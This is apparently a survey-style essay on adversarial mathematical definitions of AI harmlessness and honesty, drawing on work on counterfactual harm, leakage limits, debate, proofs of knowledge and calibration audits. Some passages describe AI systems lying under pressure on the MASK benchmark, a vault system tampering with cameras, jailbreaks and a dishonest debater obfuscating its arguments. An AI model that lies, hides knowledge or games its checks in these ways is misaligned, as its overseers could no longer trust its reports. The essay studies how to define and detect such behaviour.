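Researchers have written several mathematically sound adversarial definitions of harmlessness. Each one starts from a decision about what counts as harm, such as a list of dangerous conclusions or a choice of what would have happened otherwise. Developers can avoid judging harm by checking written rules instead, but they then face a limit on what computers can verify, which is unrelated to values.

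### Harm compared with what?

The most widely accepted definition of harm is a comparison: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They replaced "without it" with a default action, which whoever applies the formula has to choose. The harm of an action is the average over everyone affected of

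max{0, U(default) − U(actual)},

where U(actual) is a person's utility after the action and U(default) is what the same person's utility would have been under the default. Taking the maximum with zero prevents one person's gain from cancelling another's loss.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both lead to 80% survival, because half of the patients whom treatment 1 doesn't help recover anyway. But doctors prefer treatment 1, since it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. In the model, the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated, so half of the 20 allergic patients in every 100 would have lived. Treatment 2 therefore harms 10 in 100 patients compared with no treatment.

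That figure changes with the default. The model gives the following numbers of patients per 100 who die but would have lived under the default:

| Default | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 |

Each default can be the right one. If a passing stranger leaves a patient untreated, the natural default is no treatment, so the stranger has failed to help but done no harm. If a doctor does the same when the guidelines require treatment 1, the second row applies. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking. They consider this an advantage of the definition, because asking whether a treatment was effective also makes no sense without a comparison.

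The answer also depends on the patient's utility function. Suppose treatment 1 leaves every survivor with a permanent tremor. Compared with no treatment, it still does no harm to someone who cares only about survival. But a violinist might value life without a tremor at 1, life with one at 0.7 and death at 0. Half of all patients would have recovered without treatment and had no tremor, so the expected harm to the violinist is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.10, so it is now the less harmful treatment.

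The default also determines whether harmlessness is a negative property. An assistant that never replies is harmless whatever its users want if the default is silence, because it changes nothing, but its silence can be as harmful as the doctor's inaction if the default is a competent answer. Because people can have opposite preferences, no system that changes anything they care about can be harmless to everyone.

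A referee would also have trouble measuring harm. In the encryption game, the referee can encrypt the other message, but nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. A clinical trial shows only that half of untreated patients survive and that 20% of those on treatment 2 die. Those 20% might all have died without treatment, or they might all have lived, so treatment 2 could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 20 of every 100 patients who received it. Narrowing that range requires a causal model of which patients respond to which treatments.

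The definition can be useful where such a model exists. Richens and colleagues applied it to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a zero dose as the default. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. They also proved that, under mild conditions, no score based on actions and outcomes alone can reliably replace the causal model. For any such score, including ratings of single answers, circumstances can change so that the best-scoring action does harm that another action, at least as good for the user, would have avoided.

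Some cases also require a choice about which of an action's effects to count. Suppose a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a second thief from stealing $2. Bob ends up better off than he would have been, yet most people would say that the first thief harmed him. Richens and colleagues get this answer by ignoring the theft's effect on the second thief. But in a second case with the same causal structure, in which someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, they count the indirect effect. The causal model therefore can't determine which effects to count. The same question arises when an AI system gives a user dangerous instructions that the user would otherwise have found with a search engine.

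The rival definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also requires choosing a default, but the default is a level of well-being instead of an action. Roughly, an action harms people if it causes them to end up below that level when they could have done better. A customer who leaves no tip then harms the waiter only if the default includes a tip. Beckers et al. say that reasonable people can disagree about the default for euthanasia, and therefore about whether anyone has suffered harm.

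### Limiting what a questioner can learn

Some of the harm that worries AI developers would come from information. For this case, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition much closer to those used in cryptography. It limits how much more confident a questioner can become in conclusions that the model's provider considers impermissible.

Take a question and let A be the set of impermissible answers to it. Before talking to the system, the questioner gives each answer a some probability p(a), and afterwards a new probability p′(a). The leakage is the average, over the system's possible replies, of

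Σ p′(a) · log₂(p′(a)/p(a)), summed over the answers in A.

The system meets the definition if this is at most ε for every set of k questions and every starting belief in a stated range.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and only the correct one is impermissible. The questioner starts by assigning each a probability of 25%. If the system's replies raise the probability of the correct answer to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log₂(3.6), or about 1.7 bits. Because the formula multiplies by p′(a), conclusions that remain unlikely add little leakage. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is ninefold, like a rise from 10% to 90%, but it adds only a hundredth as much leakage.

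This has the form of a leakage guarantee, with the questioner's existing knowledge as the baseline. A system that returns only blank replies satisfies it with ε = 0. Unlike near access-freeness, which covers one reply at a time, the limit covers a whole conversation.

This definition considers only the changes for answers in A, while mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, adds up the changes for all answers. Suppose the system convinces the questioner of a wrong answer. The mutual information is then 2 bits, but the leakage is zero, so the system satisfies the limit. Glukhov and colleagues call this outcome perfectly acceptable from the provider's point of view.

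Choosing the set A requires a value judgement. Encryption needs no such set because it protects every fact. An equivalent guarantee here would limit mutual information for every possible question, but a system that met that limit could teach its users very little.

Somebody therefore has to list the dangerous questions first, and the impermissible answers to each. That is easy for a multiple-choice question. Glukhov and colleagues also mention a request for malicious software, for which A contains every text that includes a working program of that kind. Nobody could write out all of these texts, so a referee would need a way to recognise them, much like the test φ but for a single subject. The list can also be incomplete, just as someone listing sensitive purchases might not think of bread.

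Limiting leakage makes a system less useful. Glukhov and colleagues propose a simple method in which the system gives its real reply with probability t and otherwise returns a blank. In the example with four answers, a reply that settles the question leaks 2 bits. If the provider allows 0.2 bits, t can be at most 10%, and ordinary users get a tenth of the value they would have had. Under certain independence conditions, the leakage from separate questions adds up, so the provider would have to set t at 0.5% to stay within 0.2 bits over 20 questions.

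This method is crude because it withholds replies about train times as often as replies about poisons. A better method could be more selective, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every method. A user can learn a lot only if their question is largely unrelated to the impermissible ones, or if the replies also make a malicious questioner more confident in permitted conclusions. The limit heavily restricts what a doctor can learn about how a poison works, because a poisoner needs the same information.

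### When two inputs mean the same thing

Robustness is a narrower goal than harmlessness. It requires a system to go on behaving properly when an attacker alters its input. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, a set of notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, begin with programs that label photographs. In the usual definition, the attacker takes a photograph x that the program f labels correctly and adds a change δ whose size is at most ε. The attacker wins if f mislabels x + δ. Size here usually means

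‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …),

where δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to the individual pixels. A computer can check the size of the change without knowing what anyone wants.

But the size of a change is a poor guide to its meaning. Suppose a photograph has 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Slightly stronger sunlight might add 0.1 to every pixel, a change of size √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10. Turning 100 pixels from black to white is also a change of size 10, and it might be enough to make the 3 on a speed-limit sign look like an 8. Any ε large enough to allow the change in sunlight also allows an attacker to alter the sign in this way.

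Gluch and colleagues explain why the obvious fixes fail. Stickers change a stop sign by more than any plausible size limit ε but leave its meaning intact, so such a limit excludes attacks that people really use. With no limit, the attacker could repaint the stop sign as a yield sign, and no program could do better than chance. Researchers want a rule that allows any change that leaves the object the same object, but nobody has defined "same object" precisely.

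In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues avoided the problem by letting the program abstain, or answer "I don't know". The attacker may then submit any picture. The program may abstain only rarely on ordinary pictures, and on the attacker's pictures it must almost always either abstain or be right. A program that always abstains fails the first requirement, so the definition requires some usefulness. Their method looks for two labelling rules that both fit the training data but disagree about the new picture, and abstains if it finds such a pair.

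The method assumes that a correct label exists and that the rule that assigns it belongs to a known family of manageable size. These assumptions are reasonable for road signs. But people disagree about whether even the training examples are "harmful" or "harmless", and abstaining on unusual requests doesn't settle whose labels the system should learn.

With language models, the corresponding attack is a jailbreak, a request worded to make the model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreak tests confuse whether a model has the right aims with whether it keeps to them under attack. Their example is a benchmark that counts copying copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to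 avoid it.

Suppose such a model copies in 40% of ordinary tests and 42% of tests under attack. Its failure rate is high, but the attack has added only two percentage points. Subtracting the ordinary failure rate, as the φ framework does, separates the attack's effect from the model's ordinary failures. But someone must still decide which answers are failures, and Schwinn and colleagues point out that judgements of harm vary with culture and personal values. They also wrote that the language models researchers use as judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing, and that companies may change those models between studies.

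Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing one type of harm at a time and choosing smaller problems with clear measures, alongside broader evaluations. Clear measures are not enough by themselves. Labelling photographs has always been easy to score, but most defences proposed for it still turned out to be flawed, as Schwinn and colleagues note. Easy scoring did let other researchers prove that the defences had failed. If "harmful" stays vague, a developer can always dispute whether an attack succeeded. The risk of choosing measurable problems is that they may differ from the ones people care about. For example, a model that never prints any phrase on a list of banned phrases could still convey the same information in other words.

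### Replacing harm with a list of permissions

Developers often rely on filters, separate programs that screen requests to a model and its answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that efficient filters outside a model cannot always prevent harmful output. The result for screening answers also assumes a judge of harmfulness that nobody can consult.

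A written list of permissions would need no such judge, because a rule such as "never delete a file" concerns an event that a computer can recognise. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks how far this can go. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether to run it. Pérez-Acle considers three possible rules:

- The program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
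- It publishes the same report whichever of two secrets it receives.
- It eventually answers every request.

The gatekeeper may keep a list of permitted programs and a list of forbidden programs, but each entry needs evidence that a computer can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that, for each of the three rules, at least one list must be incomplete or contain errors.

It is possible to list every program that performs the forbidden operation, because running a program long enough exposes any violation, but no method can list every safe program. For example, a program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have tried to prove since the eighteenth century. A complete list of safe programs would let us settle this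 conjecture and others like it. It would also let us determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do.

For the other two rules, neither list can be complete. A request that has no answer today may get one tomorrow, and a program that has answered a thousand requests may still not answer the next one.

All three rules are value-neutral, and the third is also positive, since a program that does nothing breaks it. So a property can be value-neutral and still be impossible to check in every case. Cryptographers seldom face this problem because they prove properties of schemes they designed, while the gatekeeper has to judge whatever it is given.

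A time limit makes the rules checkable, since the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation for the whole period. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that, because a program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about such a program if it finished early enough for the program to act before the time limit.

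The theorem leaves open the more modest goal of finding a checkable list that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none it must refuse. The gatekeeper could then reject safe programs that nobody needs, so it wouldn't have to classify every program. Some operating systems already do this with eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of the operating system, which admits only programs it can prove safe.

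Simple lists can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every program in a simplified model with a fixed number of states. A list that admits only programs without the forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. On ordinary programs, however, the gatekeeper could do well by testing. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the known unsafe ones. The hard cases are programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, which an adversarial definition has to cover.

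Developers can also choose rules that are easier to confirm, such as "records its plan in a public log before changing any file." Once the program has done this, nothing it does later can break the rule.

However, Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is "not a model of harm", and someone has to choose the operation. An assistant with permission to send email can send a birthday greeting or a threat. Removing the permission prevents both, and a rule that allows only the greeting would need a test for what counts as a threat.

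## Can honesty be defined against an adversary?

Researchers can define most meanings of "honesty" without referring to what anyone wants. The exception is telling people what they need to know. Cryptography also has adversarial definitions of what it means to prove a claim or know a secret, and a system that does nothing can't satisfy them.

### Four kinds of honesty

Suppose an AI system sells used cars. It can fail to be honest in four ways:

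- It says that the gearbox works, although it believes the opposite. This is a failure of sincerity, even if the gearbox turns out to be fine.
- It says that the brakes are new and believes it, but they are old. This is a failure of truthfulness.
- It says that each of 100 cars has a 90% chance of passing inspection, and only 60 pass. This is a failure of calibration.
- It says nothing about a car's flood damage. This is a failure of candour.

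| | What a referee compares | Does a silent system pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Statements and beliefs | Yes |
| Truthfulness | Statements and facts | Yes |
| Calibration | Stated probabilities and how often the events happen | Yes, unless it has to make forecasts |
| Candour | What the system said and what the listener needed to know | No |

Candour depends on what the buyer wants, whereas beliefs and facts do not, even when they are hard to establish. Flood damage matters to someone who wants to drive the car, but perhaps not to someone who only wants its doors and seats.

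### A formal definition of deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception mathematically in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and apply it to small games. A system S deceives a target T about a claim if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the claim, and it is false;
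3. S does not believe the claim.

One of their games concerns an army that is strong with probability 90% and otherwise weak. The army knows its own strength and either defends its position or retreats. An opponent sees only this move and wants to attack only if the army is weak. Avoiding an attack is worth 2 to the army, and making the move that suits its strength is worth another 1. A weak army is better suited to retreating, so its payoffs are as follows:

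| Weak army's move | If the opponent attacks only armies that retreat | If the opponent never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend (bluff) | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat (honest) | 1 | 3 |

The weak army therefore bluffs. Whether this is deception depends on what the opponent believes and what the army intends, and the definition tests both using only behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. The opponent holds back but would attack if it saw that the army was weak, so it falsely believes that the army is strong. The second column shows that the weak army would retreat if the opponent were never going to attack, so the bluff is intended to prevent an attack.

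The army also meets the third condition. It defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength, even though it has just observed whether it is strong.

The definition is value-neutral because a referee has to know the army's payoffs but doesn't have to approve of them. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that detects deception by checking every possible situation, but they say this might become infeasible in larger games.

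They also compared two ways of preventing deception. The first trains the system as if its move had no effect on the other side's decision. This worked in the war game but failed in a game where the system had to tell someone which number to bet on, because the system could gain only by influencing the bet and so learned nothing. The second method needs a safe strategy to start from, but lets the system adopt any strategy that passes the deception test. The system then learned to report the number truthfully. Removing all influence amounts to silencing the system, while a precise definition of deception makes it possible to forbid less.

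The survey *AI Deception* (2025) gives a rival definition of deception that does not require attributing intentions to a machine. A signal is deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. But the survey also counts strategic silence as deception, so a system that says nothing can be deceptive under this definition.

### Testing language models for lies

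For language models, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Their test has about 1,500 examples, each built around a factual claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It works in three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where honesty conflicts with another goal, such as writing a favourable press statement.
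2. Separate, neutral questions ask the model about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, two indirect questions check that its answers are consistent.
3. Another language model works out which position each answer takes, and a program compares them.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. The ten whose rates they list lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting result is that sincerity and accuracy diverged. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more (a rank correlation of −0.60 with the honesty score).

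The honesty score treats honesty as a negative property, the absence of lying. Evading the question doesn't count as a lie, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27% of cases.

The test's automatic verdicts agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples, which is good enough to distinguish 27% from 63% but not 27% from 28%. The test also assumes an intention to mislead without checking for one. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of pressure prompt, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A critic could say that a model continuing such a draft is like a speechwriter, who doesn't personally assert the claims in the speech.

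The hardest problem is defining belief. Ren and colleagues treat a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, so a model that told the same lie in every setting would count as mistaken rather than dishonest. An observer who sees only the model's behaviour can't tell the two apart.

A full adversarial definition of sincerity would let an attacker write the prompt that pressures the model to lie. A fixed set of prompts can show that a model lies, but it can't rule out that some other prompt would make it lie.

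### Proving a claim to a sceptic

A referee can judge truthfulness without knowing what the system believes, but has to know the truth, and people often ask AI systems questions because they don't know the answer. Cryptographers have a way around this. Suppose a paint seller claims two white paints are different shades, and a buyer can't see any difference. The buyer paints one card with each, shows them to the seller, then hides them and flips a coin to decide whether to swap them. The seller looks again and has to say whether the cards were swapped.

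If the shades differ, the seller is right every time. If they are identical, the seller can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So after 20 correct answers, the buyer can be almost certain that the shades differ, even though only the seller can see the difference.

This is an interactive proof, an idea that Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A prover tries to convince a checker that a claim is true, and the definition has two parts:

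- Completeness: some honest prover can get the checker to accept every true claim.
- Soundness: for every prover and every false claim, Pr[the checker accepts] ≤ s, where s is a small number.

In the paint example, s is 2^−20. Soundness is defined against an adversarial prover, who may have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the checker works. On its own, soundness is a negative property, since a checker who rejects everything satisfies it. Completeness is positive and value-neutral, like correct decryption.

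Interactive proofs cover a huge range of problems. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, describes Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that they exist for every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are roughly the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the honest prover may need an impractical amount of time.

### Models that prove their answers

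*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to AI models. It gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but this average doesn't show whether 42 is right.

A "self-proving" model also has to convince a checking program that its answer is correct. Soundness means that the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the answer and whichever model produced it, including a model designed to cheat. The model's own success rate is only an average over the questions it usually gets. If it proves its answers 95% of the time and s is one in a million, at least 94.9999% of its answers are correct. For someone relying on a single answer, it is more useful to know that the checker will almost certainly reject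 that answer if it is wrong.

Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. Such a proof can be very short. To show that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, it is enough to check that 53 divides both and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any common divisor must also divide their difference, so none can be larger than 53.

Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. One teaches the model to imitate successful proofs. The other has the model attempt proofs and reinforces those the checker accepts, which works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. They say developers have since widely adopted the second method.

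*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines correctness and checkability as separate goals, because a model can get some questions wrong and still give sound, checkable proofs for the others.

Both kinds of guarantee depend on a reliable checker. Amit and colleagues require a person to write one for each task, which is possible for arithmetic but not for career advice. If people do the checking themselves, they make mistakes, a problem that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) discusses. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a flaw 20% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten checks all miss it is about one in ten million. But if the reviewer has misunderstood the subject, all ten checks may fail for the same reason, leaving the chance at 20%.

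### Debate and its weak point

Even a careful reviewer can't follow an argument with a million steps. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder questions this way than it could alone, provided that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

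*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function gives the wrong result. They argue over smaller and smaller details until the disagreement is about which version of a software library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

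A dishonest debater can exploit this process by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and no known method does this in a reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had also arisen in experiments with debate.

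Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this problem by letting Bob express uncertainty:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice divides the question into smaller claims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

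Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she gets it wrong. The scoring compares Bob's probabilities in each round with those he gave before, and in the last round with the human verdict.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob no longer has to find the false claim and can instead give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she repeats the trick, the error falls to about one point, so she gains almost nothing from the confusion.

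### What the debate theorem requires

The guarantee requires arguments that are not too fragile. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability e of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · e. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps, all of which must be correct, has ρ = 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance of error in the conclusion.

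With d rounds of splitting, the theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is. This holds for almost all questions.
- Soundness: whatever Alice's strategy, some Bob can limit her average score to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small number.

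For ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64. If she answers only 75% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to 0.75/64 + η, so honesty earns her more as long as η is below about 0.004. The soundness part doesn't require stability, so even if all of Alice's arguments are fragile, she can't gain by being wrong, though she may lose when she is right.

Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and a smaller η makes his task harder. The bound on his effort also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split questions into a few parts at a time.

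The current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly. It also lists three unsolved problems: the guarantee concerns average scores and doesn't ensure the right verdict in every debate, the people who judge the final claims may make systematic errors, and Alice might hide information in her choice of claims.

The theorem takes human judgement as the final authority, so the question doesn't have to be factual. Two systems could debate whether a piece of advice was useful, provided that people could judge the smaller claims. The theorem would then guarantee that the winning answer usually agrees with those judgements. As with fairness, people would supply the values that the mathematics extends to harder cases.

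### Knowing a secret

Cryptographers require more than consistent answers as proof of knowledge. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992), Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich gave what became the standard definition. Roughly, a test proves that a machine knows a secret if a program called the extractor can recover the secret by questioning any machine that passes the test often enough.

In a scheme by Claus Schnorr, for example, the secret is a number x, and everyone has a scrambled version of x that nobody can feasibly reverse.

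1. The prover picks a random number r and sends a scrambled version of it.
2. The checker picks a random number c.
3. The prover replies with r + c · x, and the checker tests this against the two scrambled numbers.

A single reply doesn't reveal x, because r is random. But the extractor can copy the prover after step 1 and give the two copies different values of c. If x is 5 and r is 7, the replies to c = 2 and c = 3 are 17 and 22, and their difference, 5, is the secret. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that keeps only remainders, but the principle is the same. A prover who could answer only one value of c would almost always fail the test.

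This is an adversarial definition of a positive property. A machine that does nothing does not satisfy it, it covers machines designed to conceal the secret, and nobody has to judge whether the secret is worth knowing. Developers can also copy an AI model and rerun it from the same point, as the extractor does, which raises the question of whether a similar method could recover what a model has learned about the world.

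### Where the analogy with AI knowledge breaks

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond by choosing actions that it predicts will look good on camera. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict the misleading video, but the people watching can't see it.

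The obvious solution is to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the right answers in simple cases. But two very different reporters would do equally well in those cases:

- The direct translator converts what the system has worked out into an answer.
- The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would say.

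The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the video misleads people, which is when an honest answer matters most. Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. If people label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong, the direct translator matches 9,900 labels, while the human simulator can match all 10,000.

The analogy with proofs of knowledge fails in two ways. First, in Schnorr's scheme, anyone can apply a one-way function to the extracted number and check that the result matches the public one, but nobody has an equivalent test for a reporter's answer about a hidden diamond. Second, Schnorr's secret is a number in an agreed format, while an AI system might represent the diamond as a pattern spread over thousands of positions in space. Someone has to find the rule that turns this pattern into "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". *ARC's first technical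 report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes this translation as the core difficulty.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the questions concern objective facts and that people understand what it means for a camera to show something false, so neither problem comes from disagreement about values.

### Probabilities that pass an audit

Many honest answers are probabilities, and calibration alone is a weak test of them. Suppose half of a hospital's patients smoke, and that 60% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers survive for five years. A program that gives every patient a 70% chance of surviving is perfectly calibrated but ignores whether the patient smokes.

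Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose a stronger test that closely resembles the encryption game. An auditor receives a patient's file with an outcome attached. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a random draw using the program's stated probability. The program passes if, for every auditor in a chosen class,

|Pr[auditor says "real" when it is real] − Pr[auditor says "real" when it is simulated]| ≤ ε.

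An auditor can catch the program that always outputs 70% by answering "real" whenever the patient is a smoker who survived. The auditor gives this answer in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of real cases and 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of simulated ones, so the program fails if ε is less than five percentage points. A program that outputs 60% for smokers and 80% for non-smokers passes this auditor's test.

Outcome indistinguishability has the form of a leakage guarantee, but its baseline is reality, so matching the baseline makes the system useful. In differential privacy, the more closely a release matches its baseline, the less anyone can learn from it. A program that ignores the patients fails outcome indistinguishability. The property is therefore positive and value-neutral but still defined against an adversary, which makes it a direct counterexample to the claim that the cryptographic method works only for negative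 properties.

The size of the program needed depends on how much access the auditor has. An auditor may see only the outcomes, see the stated probabilities as well, query the program about other patients, or read its code. In the first two cases, a suitable program exists whose size is proportional to the auditor's size divided by ε², however complicated reality is. If the auditor can make q queries, the size in Dwork and colleagues' construction grows like q raised to a power of about 1/ε², so the exponent is around 100 when ε = 0.1. They also show that, under plausible assumptions, some steep growth of this kind is unavoidable. They conclude that auditors of risk scores should be able to query the algorithm, because past predictions alone allow only a weaker test.

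Brown-Cohen and colleagues use nearly the same definition in their debate theorem. Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, so he doesn't need to know which of her claims are false.

But passing the audit doesn't prove sincerity. Suppose a system can predict exactly which patients will survive, using a pattern too complex for any auditor to detect. If half of them survive, the system could report 50% for everyone and still pass. The audit only requires the system's predictions to match what the auditors can find out, so a system can pass while withholding more accurate predictions.

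### One forecast for many aims

A good forecast can serve people with opposite aims. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. A farmer can cover a hay bale for $1, and rain would do $5 of damage to an uncovered bale. The expected damage is $1.50, so the farmer should cover the bales. A neighbour whose cheaper hay would lose only $2 a bale has an expected loss of 60 cents, so the neighbour should leave the bales uncovered. A gardener who wants rain on the plants can use the same forecast to decide when to uncover them.

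Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Omnipredictors* (2021). The theorem covers predictions of yes-or-no events and a large class of loss functions. For these functions, small changes in a user's action cause only small changes in the loss, and a compromise between two actions never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. The predictor must be multicalibrated, meaning that its probabilities are right on average within many overlapping groups of cases. Dwork and colleagues proved that multicalibration is essentially the same as passing the audit when the auditor sees the stated probabilities.

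With such a predictor, each user can apply a simple rule to convert the probability into an action. These actions are nearly as good as those of the best decision rule from a chosen collection, even if that rule was designed for that user's losses alone. The predictor's designer doesn't need to know those losses. Mechanisms optimal for every data user also served users with different losses, but only for a single count.

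This avoids the impossibility proof about opposite preferences, because the system only supplies a probability, and the farmer and the gardener make their own decisions. If the system had to decide whether to cover the field they share, it could no longer satisfy both.

Even with the theorem, somebody has to decide which event to predict. An excellent rain forecast, for example, doesn't help a farmer who is worried about hail.

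### When nobody can check the answer

No fact or later event can settle whether a novel is good or whether an apology was sufficient. Truthfulness and calibration don't apply to such questions unless people agree to treat someone's verdict as the truth, as in debate.

A claim with no correct answer can still be sincere or insincere. If a system tells an author that a manuscript is brilliant and tells the publisher that it is dull, a referee can detect the contradiction without having any opinion about the manuscript. Ren and colleagues left subjective claims out of their benchmark, but their method of comparing statements under pressure with neutral answers doesn't require a correct answer. The method does require the system to have a stable opinion, and many of its opinions may change with the wording of the question.

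### Misleading with true statements

A system can also mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose eight trials have tested a drug and three found a benefit. If an assistant accurately describes only those three, a patient may conclude that the drug works.

The formal definition of deception can cover this case, because it doesn't require a false statement. The army in the war game deceives its opponent without asserting anything. The test is whether the patient holds a false belief and whether the assistant selected the trials to influence the patient's decision. A referee could apply this test to every possible belief, just as encryption protects every fact, so nobody would have to say which false beliefs are important.

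Candour has no such solution. A seller who mentions everything can still hide the flood damage on page 200. What deserves the listener's attention depends on what the listener wants. Suppose the damaged car costs $5,000. A driver would value it at $6,000 without the damage but only $2,000 with it. A dismantler who wants the doors and seats values it at $5,500 either way. Telling the driver about the damage prevents a $3,000 loss, while telling the dismantler changes nothing. If the referee knows both buyers' preferences, it can calculate which of them the seller should have told. But candour is then a form of help that depends on each buyer's preferences, and the seller has to find out what those are.

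## Can an AI be held close to a baseline people already trust?

An AI system can satisfy a version of the privacy inequality by choosing among actions that trusted people might take and never making any action much more likely than it is for those people. This limits the probability of every kind of harm without anyone having to list the harms. But it limits the probability of success by the same factor, and it protects people only if the baseline is safe. Developers usually have to learn the baseline from examples, and a learned imitation of careful people can give some probability to actions those people would never take.

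### Choosing from the best of what people do

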